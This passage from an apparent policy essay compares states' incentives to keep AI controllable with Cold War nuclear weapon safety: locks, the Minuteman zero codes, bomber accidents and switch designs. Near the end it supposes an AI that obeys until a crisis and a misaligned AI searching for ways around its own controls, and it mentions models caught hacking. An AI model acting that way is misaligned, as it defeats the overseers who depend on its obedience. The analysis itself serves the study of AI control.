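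The sceptical interpretation is that governments talk this way because it commits them to so little. Almost everything they have agreed to is voluntary or unverifiable. The American administration shortened its review when it feared that a longer one would erode its lead. Chinese laboratories continue to release powerful open-weight models, which nobody can recall if a fault appears later. That is hard to reconcile with a deep fear of losing control.

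The sceptics have the better case that the commitment is small, because no government has yet slowed its own AI development for alignment while its rival kept going. But that doesn't show that governments have no motive to keep AI controllable. They have enforced rules against chatbots that offend the party and drawn up an accord after models were caught hacking, in both cases because the failure was already visible. A state that responds to visible failures and neglects hidden ones would have much the same record.

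Some suspect that China's appeals for restraint are tactical. A trailing state gains from any pause that gives it time to catch up, and Bessent thinks China's chips are probably many years behind. Calling for safeguards also makes Beijing look responsible to countries that worry about American companies. Thorbecke adds that Chinese officials publicly dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering, which is odd if they believe their own framework.

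In reply to this suspicion, Thorbecke argues that Beijing is obsessed with control and has little incentive to let autonomous machines operate unchecked if they might threaten the party's grip on power. The party would have this reason to control AI even if it had no concern for humanity. It closely monitors its generals and newspapers, so it would be unlikely to welcome an AI that answered to nobody. It also has more to lose at home than an American president, who would leave office in a few years anyway.

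China could be both behind in the race and afraid of its own AI, and a joint slowdown would help with both problems. But the party's fear also gives it a reason to control AI inside China, which it could do without an agreement with Washington. China's domestic conduct is therefore a better test of its motives than Xi's appeals to Trump, which would have the United States slow down too. The planned AI law could provide such a test. If it made a Chinese laboratory hold back a model that failed an evaluation for loss of control, while American laboratories kept releasing theirs, China would be giving up speed for control.

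## How rival powers invested in nuclear weapon safety

The United States and the Soviet Union also faced a choice between speed and control during the Cold War. Each raced to build nuclear weapons for fear of falling behind, and each needed those weapons to go off when ordered and at no other time. A device that made an accidental detonation less likely could also make a weapon slower to use or less reliable in a war.

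American engineers distinguish use control, which stops people from firing a weapon without authority, from detonation safety, which stops a crash, fire or electrical fault from setting it off. Use control is closer to alignment because it concerns obedience. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) explains why Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the electrical systems of American warheads, kept the two apart. Both depend on open switches, but a safety switch should close as late as possible, when the weapon is already on its way to the target, while a control switch should close soon after a genuine order arrives, so that the weapon is ready.

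### Locks for weapons in Europe

By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies, and American law required Americans to keep custody of them. In December 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases. By one account, they saw an armed aircraft on a German runway with a German pilot in the cockpit and one 18-year-old American sentry, armed with a carbine, guarding it.

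Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist from Los Alamos, travelled with the committee. Sandia engineers had recently shown him an electromechanical switch that closed only when it received the right series of electrical pulses. Agnew saw that it could work as a lock, and his idea led to the permissive action link, which interrupts a weapon's arming circuit until somebody enters the correct code. A thief might try to wire around the switch, so designers later buried it deep inside the weapon. They also built models that disable the weapon after too many wrong codes.

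President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, then compared the options in a memo attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Wiesner thought locks would probably stop a lone psychotic and would deter troops from firing without orders in a crisis. But they could not yet be guaranteed to stop an organised group from using a weapon it had seized.

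The cheapest option would have cost $2.9 million and covered only the most worrying weapons, such as the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy. The most expensive cost about $23.4 million and covered every weapon assigned to NATO, including those in American hands. Kennedy chose the most expensive on June 6, 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160, so he was paying for control over his own forces as well as his allies'.

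The locks barely reduced military readiness. Wiesner pointed out that commanders could restore the old arrangement whenever necessary by giving the code to the American officer beside the weapon. In the decision model's terms, Kennedy could gain control while giving up almost none of his chance of winning.

Even so, installation took far longer than planned. Wiesner expected to finish by August 1964, and the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work top priority. Yet Thomas Reed, a former Secretary of the Air Force, wrote in his memoirs that when two NATO members clashed in 1974, the defence secretary learned that many of the smaller weapons still had no locks. Engineers needed about two more years to finish.

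The armed forces caused some of the delay. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. OpEdNews' *The U S Nuclear Presence*, which reposts a National Security Archive collection, quotes an official named Pender who was not surprised to find the Joint Chiefs "concluding that all is well". Pender was more disturbed by the impression that units in the field would use their weapons as they saw fit, without waiting for the president.

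Stevens recalls that the locks were originally called "prescribed" action links, and that the services insisted on the milder word "permissive". Several years later, officials barred a Livermore scientist from a tour of NATO bases and openly said it was because he supported advanced locks. Commanders eventually came to support the locks because they made the weapons more useful in war. In a crisis, commanders could scatter locked weapons out of reach of a Soviet strike without losing control of them.

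The US Navy resisted code locks on its nuclear weapons longer than the other services did. In 1990 a submarine crew still needed an outside order to launch its missiles, but it did not need a code, so nothing physical stopped a crew that agreed to launch without an order. The Navy had better reasons than most to object, because submarines have trouble receiving messages and foreigners never had custody of their weapons. It added a control system later in the 1990s.

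### Eight zeros

The Minuteman missiles in the American Midwest raised the same problem, though no allies were involved. The Pentagon was considering locks for them by 1963, but the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off the decision until a feasibility report was ready. Robert McNamara, then the defence secretary, later said he had personally made sure the missiles got the locks.

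Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, told McNamara that the Strategic Air Command had set all the locks to zero and that every crew knew it. *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence* quotes McNamara's reply that he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

The Air Force denied the story, stating in a document for Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own technical manuals. A manual in force in 1973 instructed crews to keep the eight code wheels at 00000000 under normal conditions. The launch checklist included a step for turning a switch beside the wheels, but none for entering a different code. A step for entering an unlock code first appeared in a checklist from March 1978. The Air Force showed Congress the later panel.

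The manuals strongly support Blair's main point that before 1977 a crew had everything it needed to enable its missiles. Officers still had to turn launch keys, and Air Force rules required two people to watch each other near the controls, but Blair says crews had been breaking that rule all along by sleeping on duty.

The Strategic Air Command adopted a working lock in 1977 because the lock would help it save money, whereas it had set the code to zeros on an earlier lock that offered only control. It wanted to employ fewer crews, which meant the remaining officers would be on duty more often, so it decided to let one member of a crew nap. Its official history for 1977 describes the new panel as a way to prevent an unauthorised launch while one crew member slept.

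### Bombs in crashes and fires

A typical nuclear weapon contains a core of plutonium surrounded by ordinary explosive. To produce a nuclear explosion, the weapon must set off the explosive at carefully arranged points so that the blast squeezes the core evenly. In an accident, a bullet or a falling beam would more likely set it off at a single point. A weapon is one-point safe if such a lopsided blast scatters the plutonium without starting a significant nuclear reaction.

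In 1968 the American government set a numerical limit on the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion. If a weapon's explosive goes off at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. Designers had learned that for one particular starting point the chance could be about one in a thousand. Someone could still reach one in a million by assuming that an accident had only a one in a thousand chance of starting the blast there. The words "any one point" ruled out that calculation by applying the limit to each starting point separately.

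Another 1968 standard covered electrical faults. Carl Walske, the official in charge, worried about an old rule that allowed each weapon a one in a million chance of going off by mistake. With 10,000 weapons, that could mean a 1 percent chance of an accidental nuclear explosion somewhere in the stockpile. Walske limited the risk to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or about 1 in 100,000 for the whole stockpile. In an accident, the limit remained one in a million for each weapon exposed. Walske told the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the weapons, that he understood the new standards would not add to development time or cost.

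Three bomber crashes prompted these rules. Each aircraft was on airborne alert, which kept armed B-52s in the air so that a surprise Soviet attack could not destroy them all on the ground.

In January 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One came down by parachute, and the other hit the ground at full speed. Parker Jones, a Sandia scientist, later concluded in a memo that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe, as the historian Alex Wellerstein discusses in *Final switch Goldsboro 1961* (2013). Three of one bomb's four safety devices had failed, Arms Control Wonk (2013) reports. Boing Boing's *New truths revealed about 1961* (2014) cites a Sandia study which found that the crash turned one bomb's switch to "armed", and that the bomb could have detonated if the shock had not also damaged the switch's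 contacts.

According to Stevens, Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made this type of bomb respond better to the crash, and kits were on their way to the Air Force. Although the danger was known, the Air Force was still flying the bombs without the modification when the accident happened in January 1961. It then took them off duty until it had installed the kits.

In January 1966, a B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft near Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosive in two of its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium, and the United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of soil and plants. In January 1968, another B-52 crashed on the ice near Thule in Greenland, and the conventional explosive in all four of its bombs detonated. The Strategic Air Command did not end airborne alert until after this second crash.

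The Air Force ended its airborne alert flights in 1968, seven years after the Goldsboro accident. By then it needed the flights less, because missiles in silos and submarines could reach the most urgent targets. Stevens reports that officials had already cut back the flights after the Palomares accident, supposedly because of their rising cost. The end of airborne alert is therefore weaker evidence of concern for safety than it first appears.

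### The slow spread of safer designs

Tom Brumleve complained within Sandia that far more people worked on making weapons reliable than on making them safe. His managers withdrew his paper, *Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety*, and kept a single copy on file. When he rewrote it as a formal report, they declined to publish it and sent it only to selected reviewers. But they acted on his complaint and in 1968 set up a group to find safer designs. One of its early projects was a bomb meant to survive almost any crash.

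The main result, in 1972, was a new electrical system. It encloses the parts that fire the weapon behind a barrier with two openings, each covered by a device called a strong link. One strong link closes only when it receives a specific coded signal from the operator. The other closes only when it senses the motion of a real flight to the target. Tests suggested that each would fail to protect the weapon in fewer than 1 accident in 1,000. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is

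1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,

which is Walske's limit for accidents. The system also has a weak link, a part that the weapon needs in order to fire and that fire or crushing will destroy before the strong links give way.

The system was fairly simple and cheap, and the first bomb with it entered service in 1977. Some aircraft in Europe that carried this bomb were too old to send the coded signal in flight. Stevens argued that the loading crew should send the signal as late as possible. Instead, the Air Force used a bypass switch, so the bombs stood on alert in peacetime without one of their two main protections.

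The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), by a panel under the physicist Sidney Drell, gives the fullest account of how far the new designs had spread. Only 52 percent of American weapons had the new electrical system that year. Most of the stockpile still failed to meet the 1968 safety criteria, and better computer models had recently shown that some warheads were more likely to detonate by accident than designers had believed.

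| Danger | Early warning | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Troops in Europe firing without orders | Congressional tour, 1960 | Locks ordered in 1962, complete about 1976 |
| Minuteman crews launching without orders | Pentagon considering locks, 1963 | Codes sent from outside, 1977 |
| Armed bombers crashing on airborne alert | Goldsboro, 1961 | End of airborne alert, 1968 |
| Electrical faults detonating a bomb in an accident | Goldsboro, 1961 | New system designed in 1972, in 52 percent of weapons by 1990 |
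| Fire or a crash involving SRAM-A missiles on parked bombers | Warnings from 1974 | Missiles off alert, 1990 |

The panel blamed the Cold War for much of this. Official policy was "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", and producing new weapons had taken priority over the programme that updated old ones. The Pentagon took the SRAM-A off alert only after the public learned of the danger. Management was also weak. The Department of Energy's top nuclear weapons post had no permanent holder for more than three years before October 1990.

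In 1983 the US government decided against using a safer explosive in the W88, a new warhead for submarine missiles, because it would have reduced the weapon's performance. Insensitive high explosive is very hard to set off by accident, but it holds only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as the ordinary explosive, so a warhead needs more of it. To use it, the Navy would have had to accept slightly smaller explosions, about 10 percent less range, or seven warheads on each missile instead of eight.

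Officials judged the gain in safety to be very small, because the Navy handles its missiles in isolated places. The panel was less sure, partly because the warheads sit around a rocket motor whose fuel can explode. A safer fuel would have reduced the missile's range by less than 4 percent. The locks Kennedy bought had taken almost nothing away from his weapons, but two decades later the government refused to give up a tenth of a missile's range for a safety benefit it considered minor.

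Most of the remaining safety problems ended with the Cold War. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, by the Los Alamos Study Group, an organisation critical of nuclear weapons, attributes this largely to the retirement of old weapons.

### Soviet controls

Much less is public about the Soviet side. Reed wrote that the Soviet Union never put American-style locks in its weapons and relied on "people watching people who watched still other people", but Anatoly Gribkov, a Soviet general, implied in his account that some technical controls existed at some point. American officials approached Moscow about locks in 1971, but the Soviets weren't interested.

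Layers of watchers suit a government that fears its own officers, and they resemble the rival security agencies that rulers funded to prevent coups. If Reed is right, both powers invested in obedience, but the Soviet Union did so with the method it already used to keep the army loyal to the party. This fits a selfish motive well. It is weak evidence about efforts to prevent accidents, since a watcher can stop a disloyal officer but not an electrical fault.

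### Near misses and a perfect record

No nuclear weapon has produced a nuclear explosion by accident. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that this record owes more to luck than it seems to. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder and shot at it. The wrong alarm sounded at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Sagan found that military organisations often hid such events or treated them as proof that the safeguards worked, and so learned less from them than they should have.

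Stevens's history supports Sagan on this, though Stevens spent a career inside the system. In 1962, airmen unloaded four bombs from an aircraft at an overseas base and found their arming switches in the armed position. A Sandia engineer spent seven months tracing the cause to a loose nut that had connected an unused heating circuit to an arming line. The incident did not meet the Pentagon's definition of an accident, so anyone who judged the system by its list of accidents would have missed it. Sandia still used what the engineer learned to improve later designs.

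Minuteman missiles also had malfunctions that risked an accidental launch. Blair cites a 1962 manual which warned that after one kind of malfunction, a single further error could begin a launch. The crew could then prevent the launch for about two hours and forty minutes. During several such alarms, a security team parked a truck on the silo lid, hoping the truck would fall in and crush the missile if the lid opened.

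The lack of any accidental nuclear explosion is only weak evidence that the weapons met Walske's safety limit. The Pentagon lists 32 accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. If each had carried a 10 percent chance of a nuclear explosion, the chance of getting through all 32 without one would have been only about 3 percent, so the risk per accident was very probably below 10 percent. But if each had carried a 1 percent chance, which is 10,000 times Walske's limit, the chance of no explosion would still have been 72 percent. The record is even weaker evidence because some of these accidents involved incomplete weapons that could not have produced a nuclear explosion.

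The safety devices deserve some of the credit, since a switch worked at Goldsboro. Sagan's critics could fairly say that engineers install four devices because they expect some to fail. But The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* reports that Jones, who knew the bomb well, judged that it "did not possess adequate safety" for airborne alert, the role in which the Air Force had flown it.

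### How far bombs resemble AI

An unsafe bomb still deters an enemy, so the United States could leave old switches in its weapons for decades and lose hardly any of their military value. The closer AI equivalent is a system that obeys day to day and fails only in a crisis. Until then it would be about as useful as an unsafe bomb, and a state could delay repairs just as long. If an AI ignored one order in ten, the state would have to fix it before relying on it.

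A bomb has no goals, so its safety switch works the same way whether or not engineers are testing it, and it will behave in the next fire as it did in the last one at the same temperature. The locks on nuclear weapons are a closer parallel to AI alignment, because their designers had to plan for an intelligent opponent. They aimed to defeat even a thief who had the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory. But that thief would be outside the weapon, whereas a misaligned AI could itself look for ways around its own controls.

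Engineers could also test a weapon's safety in parts. They burned and crushed strong links individually, then multiplied the results. But the House Armed Services Committee panel considered it physically impossible to confirm a risk of one in a million for every kind of accident. Nobody can yet test an AI's obedience separately from the rest of the system. Two safeguards trained on the same data may also fail together, so multiplying their failure rates could greatly underestimate the risk that both fail.

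An accidental explosion at Goldsboro would have killed Americans first, which gave Washington a strong private reason to prevent it. The accidents at Palomares and Thule happened on foreign soil, but the United States cleaned up both sites and had to negotiate with the Spanish and Danish governments. After each accident, the US government could still pay for the damage and change its rules. It ordered a review of bomb safety after Palomares and grounded the alert flights after Thule. A state that lost control of its most capable AI might not be able to pay for the damage or change its rules.
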